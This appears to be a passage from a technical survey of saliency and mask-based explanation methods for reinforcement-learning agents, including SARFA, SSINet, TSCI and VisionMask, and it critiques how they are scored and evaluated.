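The researchers checked the method on agents with a known flaw. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most probable action, and trained a network to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps distinguished them in all three games tested, because the flawed agents' maps highlighted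 the hint pixels. This is good evidence that blurring can find a strong cause in a known place, but weaker evidence that it can find the causes when a policy combines many weak cues.

The scoring formula has two defects that a better removal rule would not fix. First, it measures changes in the logits, which can all shift by the same amount without changing the action probabilities. If blurring a region raised each of four logits by 1, the region would score $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1+1+1) = 2$, although the policy had not changed. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. Second, the formula adds up the changes for all the actions, including those the agent did not take. The map therefore shows which regions the output is sensitive to, and these are not necessarily the regions that led to the chosen action.

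Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found computational evidence of the second defect. They replaced the learned weights in the output layer of deep Q-networks with random ones. This should greatly alter any map that reflects what the agent learned, but the blur maps changed relatively little. The scoring formula was mainly at fault, because scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the learned weights, while covering regions with black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference.

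Another limit is that the method blurs only the current frame, although Greydanus and colleagues' recurrent agents also kept a memory of earlier ones. In Pong, the map often highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the approaching ball. The researchers explained this by saying that the ball moves predictably, so the agent need not watch it in every frame. If so, the ball still helps to cause the paddle's movements, but through earlier frames that the method did not alter.

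### Removing whole objects

Iyer and colleagues considered pixel maps unintelligible to most people, and scored objects instead. Their program finds each object by template matching, which slides a small picture of the object across the screen and looks for the best fit. It then paints over the object with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score is the resulting change in the value of the chosen action:

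$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the screen without the object. Unlike the squared scores, this one can be positive or negative. A positive score marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the action's expected return, and a negative score marks a "bad" one.

Looking only at the chosen action removes one source of error, but the score still does not explain why the agent preferred that action. Suppose a ghost is to the left of Ms. Pac-Man, and the agent values moving left at 1 and moving right at 3. Without the ghost, the values would be 5 and 4, and the agent would move left. The ghost therefore causes the agent to move right, yet its score is $3 - 4 = -1$, which means that it makes moving right less attractive. The score correctly measures the ghost's effect on the expected return of moving right, but not its effect on the choice, which depends on how the two values compare.

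Iyer and colleagues tested whether the maps helped people predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move. The 40 participants watched short clips, then half saw the last frames as ordinary screenshots and half as object saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of moves correctly and the map group 58.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results varied by situation. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets.

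### SARFA: specificity and relevance

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method designed to explain why an agent chooses one action over the others. The paper introduces it with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop. Removing the knight would spoil this move in particular, so the knight should receive a high saliency score.

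The white queen on d1 plays no part in the trap. Removing it lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, because White's position becomes much worse whatever White does next. Both older methods still highlight the queen. Puri and colleagues' first requirement, specificity, is that a feature should score highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action relative to the other actions.

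Removing the black pawn on c6 leaves the value of the bishop's move to b6 unchanged, but makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive. This changes the overall policy, so blur saliency's formula highlights the pawn. Under the second requirement, relevance, a feature should score low if removing it mainly changes the values of actions other than the chosen one. Iyer and colleagues' score already meets this requirement, since the value of the chosen move does not change.

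SARFA measures the two properties separately. For specificity, it converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes the fall in the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ when the observation changes from $s$ to $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action and converts the remaining values into shares of their own:

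$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad a \neq \hat a$$

It then measures how far these shares move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as $D$ grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

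$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The following example uses invented numbers, not ones from Puri and colleagues, to illustrate the formulas. An agent values three actions at $(2, 1, 1)$ and takes the first. That action's share is $e^2/(e^2+2e) = 0.576$.

| Feature removed | New action values | Change in Q of the chosen action | Half the squared change, all actions | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
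| A | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.90 | 0.263 |

Feature B resembles the white queen. Removing it lowers every action's value by 1, which doesn't change the agent's preferences. Object saliency gives both A and B a score of 1, and the squared formula scores B three times as high as A. SARFA gives B a score of zero. It corrects an error in both older scores by subtracting out changes that affect all actions equally.

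The relevance term has much less effect. Feature C resembles the c6 pawn, because removing it improves only an action that the agent did not take. It still scores 0.263, about two-thirds as much as A, and would score 0.267 with no penalty ($K = 1$). This is mostly because of the softmax. When another action improves, the chosen action's share falls, so $\Delta p$ rises even though the chosen action's value has not changed. The harmonic mean then stays close to $2\Delta p$ unless $K$ is small too. $D$ would have to reach $1 + 1/\Delta p$, or 7.5 in this case, to halve the score. With two other actions that start out equal, $D$ can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The penalty can be stronger in chess, where there are many legal moves and one that looked hopeless may become good.

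A strong penalty would not always be desirable, however. Suppose removing C gave $(2, 3, 1)$. The agent would switch to the second action, so C would be a but-for cause of its choice. If someone asked why Stockfish moved the bishop to b6 rather than b4, the pawn on c6 might well be part of the answer. Puri and colleagues define relevance so that such features count as distractions. This definition suits a person who wants to know what makes the chosen move work, but it can hide a feature that decided between two moves.

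SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the action values in the example by ten would not change any of the agent's choices, but it would raise A's score from 0.39 to 0.80, because the softmax depends on the absolute gaps between values. A chess program that scores positions in hundredths of a pawn would therefore produce a different map from one that uses whole pawns, unless the values were rescaled first. SARFA also has no clear way to show that a feature counted against the chosen action. Removing such a feature raises the action's probability, so $\Delta p$ is negative and the formula no longer gives a number between 0 and 1.

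Removing pieces creates its own problems. Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. Removing the bishop makes its move to b6 illegal, so the formulas need a special rule for the piece that moved. Kings must stay on the board. Empty squares receive no score because there is nothing on them to remove, although an open file or a free escape square may be the entire reason for a move. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the problem with empty squares and propose adding pieces as well as removing them.

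On Atari games, Huber and colleagues found that SARFA's results depended heavily on the removal rule. They started with a fully hidden screen, uncovered the highest-scoring pixels first, and tracked the chosen action's advantage, which is its value minus the state value. SARFA did better than every other method in three of four games when the screen was hidden with black, but worse on average than a randomly generated map in all four when it was hidden with random pixels. Switching SARFA's own removal rule from black to noise largely reversed this pattern.

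### The chess studies

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 strong club players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur saliency's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object saliency's formula | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

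Players solved more puzzles, and did so faster, with SARFA's maps. They did worse with maps from the two older scores than with no map. If the 600 attempts were split evenly, each percentage comes from about 150 attempts. The 16-percentage-point gap between SARFA and no map would then be unlikely to arise by chance, though attempts by the same player are not independent.

The paper's text does not match these results. It calls Iyer and colleagues' maps "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", yet players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with none, and took longer. The introduction says that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but the table supports neither figure. In the table, SARFA's accuracy is 32 percentage points higher than one older method's and 48 points higher than the other's, and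 it reduced time by about 6% and 34%.

For a second test, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA matched the experts better than the older scores did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, so a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The harmonic mean also did better than either component alone and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. Removing from each position one piece that the experts had considered unimportant left the area at 0.92.

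Neither test shows that SARFA's maps are faithful to the chess program. The project's page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes the benchmark as a comparison with "what experts actually pay attention to". Huber and colleagues object that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's. Stockfish 10 chose its moves by searching through millions of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with hand-written rules, so the pieces it depended on may not be the ones a master would point to. If a program found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would differ from the experts' choices and score lower. The puzzle study has the same weakness, because a map that highlights the pieces in a winning tactic is a useful hint even if the program's decision did not depend on those pieces.

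### Why redundant causes score zero

Every method that removes features one at a time misses causes that are each sufficient on their own. In the earlier example of a car that brakes for a red light or for a stopped car ahead, removing either cause alone leaves the output unchanged. The squared change and the change in $Q$ are then zero, and so is $\Delta p$, which makes SARFA zero for any value of $K$. A different formula cannot fix this, because any formula that gave a positive score when the output stayed the same would give that score to every feature the policy ignores, such as the wet road.

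Gradients fail in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Nudging either input also leaves it unchanged, so perturbation and gradient methods both assign zero importance to both inputs.

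In real policies, partly redundant features usually receive small scores instead of zero. Suppose that the car brakes with probability 0.99 if it sees either cause alone, 0.999 if it sees both, and 0.01 if it sees neither. Each cause has a SARFA score of about 0.02, although removing both would almost eliminate the braking. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is much larger in logits than in probabilities, so blur saliency's formula, which uses logits, would be less affected in this case.

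Shi and colleagues showed, by masking frames, that an Atari agent's stacked frames are partly redundant in this way. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each feature independently may produce incorrect maps, and suggest removing several features at once.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) offers a partial remedy for models of tabular data. Its method removes a feature from the actual case and also inserts that feature alone into other recorded cases. If the feature has an effect by itself but little or none in context, and the remaining features reproduce most of the lost effect, the method labels it redundant. In the example of the braking car, with a moment of clear, dry road as the comparison, the method would label the red light and the stopped car redundant and the wet road inactive. For models trained on data with known rules, the labels matched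 those rules in 95% of cases.

The remedy works only when a single feature is enough to produce the output. Suppose a car brakes if a pedestrian is near the road and walking towards it, or if the car ahead is close and slowing down. When all four conditions hold, removing any one still leaves one complete pair to trigger the brakes, and no condition triggers them alone, so all four features would be labelled inactive.

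## Learned masks that search for causal features

A test that removes one feature at a time misses redundant causes. Testing groups of features would catch them, but the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Twenty objects form about a million groups, and nobody could run an agent on every group of the 28,224 numbers in a stacked Atari observation. Learned-mask methods instead train a second network to propose a group. The agent's weights stay fixed while the second network learns to hide as much of the observation as it can without changing what the agent does.

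The result is an approximate sufficient set. For example, if a car brakes when either of two pairs of conditions holds, and both hold, a good mask would keep one complete pair and omit the other. This omission is a failure of coverage completeness, and training a mask to be small encourages it.

### SSINet

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called SSINet to produce masks for agents that act on images. An encoder compresses the screen into a small grid of features, and a decoder expands the grid into a mask with one value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. The encoder is a fixed copy of the agent's early layers, so only the decoder learns. Reusing these layers speeds up training and reduces the risk of overfitting.

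Training multiplies the screen $s_i$ by its mask $m_i$, runs the frozen policy on the result, and compares the output with the policy's output for the full screen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSINet}} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i \rVert_1$$

The first term is a form of action matching, because it is zero when the policy acts identically on the masked and full screens. The second term adds up the mask's values, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. The training data were 50,000 pairs of screens and actions recorded from the agent, without human labels.

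Multiplying by a mask removes a pixel by turning it black, which doesn't work for objects that are already black. Their pixel values are the same whether the mask is 0 or 1, so the size penalty pushes the mask to 0. In the Atari game Tennis, an object that matters for play is black, so Shi and colleagues brightened every pixel slightly before masking.

The researchers also tested SSINet in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent follows a lane. Raising $\alpha$ narrowed the masks to the inner sides of the lane markings and the nearest stretch of road. To check the masks, they marked the right edge line and the centre line by hand, then measured how much of the lines each mask kept and how much of the background it hid. On four maps, the product of these two measures explained 50% to 76% of the variation in how well the masked agent drove. This is reasonable evidence that the frozen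 agent steers by the lines, because the researchers changed the agent's input and measured how it then drove.

Their explanation of failures is less well supported. When the agent got stuck on unfamiliar maps, the mask had moved from the edge line to a lake and some grass, which they interpreted as a shift in the agent's attention. But the training scene was a plain map without these situations, so the mask network may generalise as badly as the agent, and a strange mask on a new map could be the mask network's error.

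### From Granger causality to a training loss

A year later, Shi and colleagues developed this approach into a temporal-spatial causal interpretation model, or TSCI. TSCI gives each of the four stacked frames its own mask values, whereas SSINet applies the same mask to all four. TSCI also starts from a definition of cause adapted from Granger's idea that a cause improves prediction. Under this definition, a group of features causes a sequence of actions if the policy chooses better actions with the group than without it.

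To measure "better", the definition compares the policy with an ideal one. Let $F$ be all the features, $A$ any group of them, and $x_t^A$ the observation at step $t$ with only the features in $A$. The error with those features is

$$\varepsilon_t(A) = d\big(a_t^*,\, \pi(x_t^A)\big) + \alpha\,\big\lvert V^*(x_t) - V(x_t^A)\big\rvert$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the optimal action, $V^*$ is the optimal state value, and $d$ is a distance between actions or between distributions over actions. The value term is optional and has a small weight $\alpha$. The contribution of a group $S$ is the rise in error when $S$ is missing, added up over an episode with later steps discounted:

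$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big[\varepsilon_t(F \setminus S) - \varepsilon_t(F)\big]$$

If $\Delta(S)$ is positive, $S$ contains at least one cause. To exclude features that are not causes, Shi and colleagues require $\Delta(S') > 0$ for every non-empty subset $S'$ of the chosen group $K$.

Nobody knows the optimal action in most games, so this condition can't serve directly as a training target. The solution is to look at the features left out of $K$, which should contribute nothing, and to apply the triangle inequality. The distance from one point to another is never more than the distance by way of a third:

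$$d\big(a_t^*, \pi(x_t^K)\big) \le d\big(a_t^*, \pi(x_t)\big) + d\big(\pi(x_t), \pi(x_t^K)\big)$$

Moving the middle term to the left gives the rise in error caused by hiding everything outside $K$. That rise cannot exceed the distance between the policy's own two outputs. The same step works for the values, and adding up over the episode gives a bound without any optimal quantities:

$$\Delta(F \setminus K) \le B(K) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Big[ d\big(\pi(x_t^K), \pi(x_t)\big) + \alpha\,\big\lvert V(x_t^K) - V(x_t)\big\rvert \Big]$$

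If $B(K)$ is zero, the excluded features as a group add nothing. TSCI therefore looks for the largest set it can exclude while keeping the bound at zero. Writing $g(x_t)$ for the mask, and $B(g)$ for the bound when the policy receives $x_t \odot g(x_t)$, the final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TSCI}} = B(g) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert 1 - g(x_t) \rVert_1$$

The last term rewards hiding pixels. Since mask values lie between 0 and 1, it equals $\beta$ times the sum of the mask's values, minus a constant. TSCI thus has the same two penalties as SSINet, one for changed behaviour and one for mask size.

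The triangle step also changes what counts as a cause. Suppose a policy wrongly brakes whenever a billboard is in view. Removing the billboard brings the action closer to the optimal one, so $\Delta$ is negative and the billboard is not a cause under the original definition. The bound compares the policy only with itself, so the training loss penalises hiding the billboard. This is better for explaining the policy as it is, including its mistakes.

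Shi and colleagues trained TSCI on 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each, recorded from Atari agents. As in SSINet, the encoder is a copy of the agent's early layers, and training changes only the decoder. The input is each episode's sequence of observations, and the targets are the agent's actions and state values.

The sum over an episode explains less about long-term behaviour than they suggest, because the observations are recordings and a poor mask at one step does not change what the agent observes at the next. For an agent without a memory, the loss is a weighted sum of single-step mismatches, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the last of 64 steps counts about half as much as the first. A mask at one step affects later steps only if the agent is recurrent, because its memory carries forward the effects of earlier masked frames.

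### The braking car again

Replacing the original condition with the trained loss can change which features are selected. The car in the example brakes if the light is red ($L = 1$) or the car ahead has stopped ($C = 1$), and it ignores the wet road ($W = 1$). Suppose that all three features are 1, braking is the optimal action, and the distance between braking and driving on is 1. A mask value of 0 sets a feature to 0, and the loss here omits the optional value term.

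| Features kept | Action | Mismatch | Trained loss, apart from a constant | Original condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drives on | 1 | 1 | Yes, trivially |
| W | Drives on | 1 | 1 + β | No |
| L | Brakes | 0 | β | No |
| C | Brakes | 0 | β | No |
| L and C | Brakes | 0 | 2β | No |
| L, C and W | Brakes | 0 | 3β | No |

Under the original condition, removing any one part of the chosen group by itself must raise the error. Removing $L$ alone changes nothing because the car still brakes for $C$, so no acceptable group can contain $L$. The same argument excludes $C$, and $W$ is excluded because it never matters. Only the empty group meets the condition, because it has no parts to test.

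For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the trained loss is lowest when the mask keeps $L$ alone or $C$ alone. Keeping both raises the loss without any benefit. TSCI's loss therefore favours a small sufficient set, and a viewer who reads the mask as a complete list of causes would wrongly conclude that one of the two had no influence. The set isn't unique, although the derivation refers to "the maximal set" of excluded features.

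Summing each feature's contribution over a whole drive partly fixes the original condition. If the car sometimes meets a red light on an empty road and sometimes a stopped car at a green light, both totals are positive, and the condition accepts $\{L, C\}$. But TSCI draws a separate mask for each observation, and when both causes are present at once, its loss is still lower if the mask drops one of them.

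On a real screen, which of the two causes the mask keeps depends on their size. If the traffic light covers 10 pixels and the stopped car covers 300, the mask will keep the light because it adds less to the penalty, even though it matters no more than the car. Varying the penalty does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues proposed ranking features by which ones survive as the penalty rises, but here one cause disappears at any positive penalty while an equally effective one survives until $\beta$ reaches 1.

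The values within a mask are also hard to interpret as strengths. A different car might brake only when both causes are present, with a network that detects the light at 30% of its full input value but needs 90% for the car ahead. The lowest mask values that preserve the braking are then just above 0.3 for the light and 0.9 for the car ahead. Yet removing either feature would stop the braking, so each is a but-for cause. The mask shows how far each feature can fade before the action changes, which is not the ordering that the saliency criterion requires. Shi and colleagues caution that frames that look faint in their maps may still be important, and that the apparent saliency depends on $\beta$.

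Finally, multiplying by a mask cannot hide a feature whose value is already 0. Suppose the light is green ($L = 0$), the road ahead is clear ($C = 0$), and the first car drives on. An empty mask leaves $L$ and $C$ unchanged, so the loss selects no features, even though turning the light red would have stopped the car.

### What the TSCI scores measure

Shi and colleagues compared TSCI with older methods by training new policies on only the pixels each method selected. The table gives the average scores over five training runs, along with SSINet's scores from the same kind of test in 2020.

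| Game | TSCI | SSINet | SARFA | Blur saliency | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2903 | 2755 | 2369 | 1741 | 819 |
| Seaquest | 2517 | 2357 | 2085 | 1830 | 836 |

TSCI's scores are 23% and 21% higher than SARFA's, and 5% and 7% higher than SSINet's. Neither paper's table gives the spread between runs or the score of a policy trained in the same way on the full screen. The blur and gradient figures match those in the 2020 paper apart from decimals, so they probably come from the earlier runs.

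These scores show that the selected pixels are enough for some policy to play well, but not that the explained agent used them. If an agent steers by the left edge of the road and a faulty method selects only the right edge, a new policy could learn to steer by the right edge and score just as well. Conversely, if an agent relies on a poor cue, a faithful map will show that cue, and a policy trained on it will score badly.

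A new policy can also learn from the shape of the mask. The network that draws the mask takes the whole screen as input, so it could reveal a patch of sky on the left whenever the car should turn left, and on the right whenever it should turn right. The policy could then choose the correct turn from the patch's position, even though the sky contains no information about the road. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this kind of leak for gradient-based maps of small photographs. They trained a classifier on the outlines of the masks alone, with no pixel values. Its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

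The leak can be worse when a mask network and a predictor train together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines one such method, which reveals a single pixel of a handwritten digit. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits because the choice of pixel had become a code for the answer. TSCI's masks train against a frozen agent, which cannot learn a new code, so this danger is smaller during mask training, but it returns when researchers train fresh policies on the masked screens. The paper raises the same objection to ROAR, a standard test that deletes the highlighted features and retrains the model.

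Leaks can conceal that an explanation omits a cause, as well as reward it for including an irrelevant feature. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three random bits. The answer copies the first bit 90% of the time if the third bit is 1, and the second bit 90% of the time if the third bit is 0. An explanation reveals only the bit that the answer copies. Someone who knew only the revealed bit's value would be right 70% of the time. A retrained predictor can work out the third bit from which position is visible, so it is right 90% of the time, as it would be with all three bits. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanation has left out a feature that matters in every case.

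Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" if the choice of features carries information about the answer beyond what the values of those features provide. They prove that ROAR can give its best possible score to an encoding explanation. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports a related result for artificial data built from logic gates, where retrained models recovered information from the masks themselves, most consistently when the rules combined inputs in complex ways. These results do not establish that TSCI's masks leak information, but the scores of newly trained policies cannot rule it out.

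Shi and colleagues also ran the frozen agent on masked screens, which is a better test. Over seven evaluation episodes, the masked agent's return was at least as high as the original agent's. They also trained the same mask network with two objectives that treat each moment separately. The resulting masks preserved the return as well as TSCI's did, but the agent's actions and state values stayed closer to the originals with TSCI's masks. TSCI also did best on an undiscounted version of its own training loss, which was to be expected.

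A return above the original is a problem for an explanation because it means the masks did not preserve the agent's behaviour exactly. The same happened with SSINet in Duckietown, where the masked agent did better than the original on nine of ten maps. The masks may have removed distractions that caused the original agent's mistakes, in which case they left out some of the causes of its behaviour.

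The frozen agent also receives mostly black screens, which are outside its training distribution. Jethani and colleagues object to masking the inputs of an unchanged model for this reason. Training a mask adds to the problem because it follows the gradient through the agent to find masks that reproduce the action. It can settle on a pattern that happens to trigger the right output, even if the agent does not respond to that pattern on ordinary screens.

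Shi and colleagues also used TSCI to compare agents trained by two algorithms, PPO and A2C. They concluded that the PPO agent was better "in terms of feature saliency and completeness", but defined neither term and judged both from pictures.

### VisionMask

When a mask is trained only to preserve the chosen action, nothing in the training rewards keeping redundant causes. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisionMask, a method that adds pressure to include them. VisionMask, which appeared at IJCAI 2025, produces one map for every available action. It also takes into account what remains of the screen when the mapped features are removed.

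For each action $i$, the network produces a mask $m_i$ and two edited screens. One keeps the masked region and fills the rest with a reference value $r$, usually the game's background colour. The other does the reverse:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The frozen agent then runs on both. Let $z_{ij}$ be its logit for action $j$ on screen $s_i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full screen. Apart from a constant factor, the contrast between actions has two parts:

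$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ is small when the mask for the chosen action leads the agent to prefer that action over the others. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ is small when the chosen action has a higher logit under its own mask than under the masks for other actions. For example, if Mario jumps, the jump logit should be higher under the mask for jumping than under the mask for walking left. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ compares raw logits, it responds to shifts that affect all actions equally, as blur saliency's formula does.

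The contrast between features concerns the leftover screen $\tilde{s}_i$. Zuo and colleagues reason that if the mask has captured everything relevant, the agent should have no basis for choosing an action from this screen, so its action probabilities should be as equal as possible. Another term keeps the average mask value near a preset area. They describe this area as a maximum, but the formula penalises the absolute difference, so it also penalises masks smaller than the preset.

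In principle, the leftover screen reveals redundant causes. Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.99 when it sees a red light, a stopped car, or both, and with probability 0.5 when it sees neither. If the mask keeps only the red light, the leftover screen still contains the stopped car, and the agent brakes with probability 0.99. If the mask keeps both, the agent brakes with probability 0.5 on the leftover screen. The training term rewards this result, so it favours keeping both causes.

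This depends on the agent being undecided without evidence. A more typical car would drive on, braking with probability 0.01 when neither cause is present. A split of 0.01 to 0.99 is as uneven as 0.99 to 0.01, so the term that rewards indecision no longer distinguishes $\{L\}$ from $\{L, C\}$, and the choice between them depends on the area term. Many policies have a default action like this, such as accelerating in a racing game. A term that rewarded a fall in the probability of the chosen action would suit them better.

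The measurements suggest that the contrast between features did little in practice. Zuo and colleagues trained VisionMask on Super Mario Bros with parts of the loss switched off, then ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and records the probability of the chosen action. A lower average probability is better. The average was 23.7% with the contrast between actions alone and 23.8% when the contrast between features was added. Only the area term improved it, to 20.4%.

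VisionMask's strongest results are for reproducing the agent's action. The next table shows how often the frozen agent took the same action on the masked screen as on the full one. Explainer, also in the table, is a 2022 method that learns masks for image classifiers.

| Environment | Blur saliency | SARFA | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9% | 16.9% | 92.2% | 95.9% |
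| Enduro | 27.4% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 44.6% | 44.8% | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1% | 42.4% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom (3D shooter) | 75.2% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 92.7% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.1% |

The learned masks have an advantage here because they were trained for almost this same test. The older scores were not designed as masks. A SARFA score of 0.1 means that a feature had a small effect, but the test uses it to dim a pixel to a tenth of its strength. The comparison with Explainer is fairer, but gaps of one or two percentage points are weak evidence, since the accuracy of VisionMask's default version on Super Mario Bros is 95.9%, 96.0% or 97.8% depending on the table.

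VisionMask and SARFA are much closer on the deletion test. Outside Super Mario Bros, VisionMask won by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, even in Enduro, where its accuracy was 71 points higher. This pattern would appear if VisionMask selected a small set of pixels that was enough to preserve the action, but deleting those pixels left other causes in place. Deletion results also depend on how an agent reacts to partly erased screens, so they don't prove that the masks miss causes.

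Researchers partly choose how much of the screen a map highlights. When Zuo and colleagues set the preset area to 10%, 20% and 40% of the screen, accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.9% and the deletion result did not change, but the maps became much more diffuse. Their sparseness, which measures how unevenly a map spreads its scores, fell from 79.0% to 48.1%. The results also depended on the reference value used to fill hidden regions. Black gave a better deletion result than the background colour (16.8% against 20.4%), but a worse result when pixels were added back.

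The researchers also erased some highlighted objects and ran the agent again. Erasing a Piranha Plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right, and erasing a shark in Seaquest stopped the submarine from firing. In another Seaquest scene, the oxygen gauge had 53.5% of the map's total score, and erasing half of it changed the action from diving and firing to moving left at the surface. These edits are but-for tests on the frozen agent, so they are better evidence for the maps in those scenes than the overall accuracy is. But apart from an occasional control, such as the ground behind Mario, the researchers erased only what the map had highlighted, which cannot reveal a cause the map left out.

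## Completeness as leaving no causal feature out

Coverage completeness is the demand that an explanation omit no feature that drives the decision. Applying it requires a removal rule and a definition of "drives". The but-for test is too narrow because it misses redundant causes. A definition that allows for redundancy counts feature $i$ as a cause if there is some set $R$ of other features for which

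$$f(x_{-R}) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_{-(R \cup \{i\})}) \neq f(x)$$

Here $x_{-R}$ is the observation without the features in $R$. Feature $i$ is a cause if, for some $R$, removing $R$ leaves the action unchanged but removing $i$ as well changes it. If $R$ is empty, this is the but-for test. For the car that brakes for a red light or a stopped car, the light counts as a cause when $R$ contains the stopped car. The definition follows Halpern and Pearl's 2001 version but allows only the contingencies that the removal rule can create. An explanation has coverage completeness if it contains every feature that is a cause under this definition.

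### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers usually test something weaker. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, measured two properties of a highlighted set $K$. If $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer, the measurements are

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = m(x) - m(x_K), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x_{-K})$$

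Sufficiency tests keep only the highlighted features, and a small gap between the new output and the original means that those features reproduce the output. Comprehensiveness tests remove the highlighted features, and a large drop in the output means that it depended on them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) equates comprehensiveness with necessity.

The next table applies both measurements to three invented cars. Every condition named in a car's rule currently holds, so all three cars brake.

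| The car brakes if | Highlighted | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness | Omitted cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light is red or the car ahead has stopped | red light | 0 | 0 | stopped car |
| the light is red or the car ahead has stopped | both | 0 | 1 | none |
| the light is red and the car ahead has stopped | red light | 1 | 1 | stopped car |
| the light is red, or the car ahead is near and slowing | red light, near | 0 | 1 | slowing |

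The highlighted set in the first row passes the sufficiency test perfectly but omits a cause, and the set in the third row does the same on the comprehensiveness test. The set in the last row passes both tests, because the red light alone triggers the brakes and "slowing" alone does not. It still omits "slowing", which is a cause because, when the light is green, the car brakes only if the car ahead is both near and slowing.

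Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set "complete" if it passes both tests and no smaller part of it does. This is a third sense of the word, distinct from coverage and additive completeness, and the last row of the table shows that it does not guarantee coverage. They approximated these sets for three image classifiers, replacing hidden pixels with zeros. On average, about 4% of an image was enough to keep the same label, while sets that passed both tests and also matched the classifier's original confidence contained about 53%.

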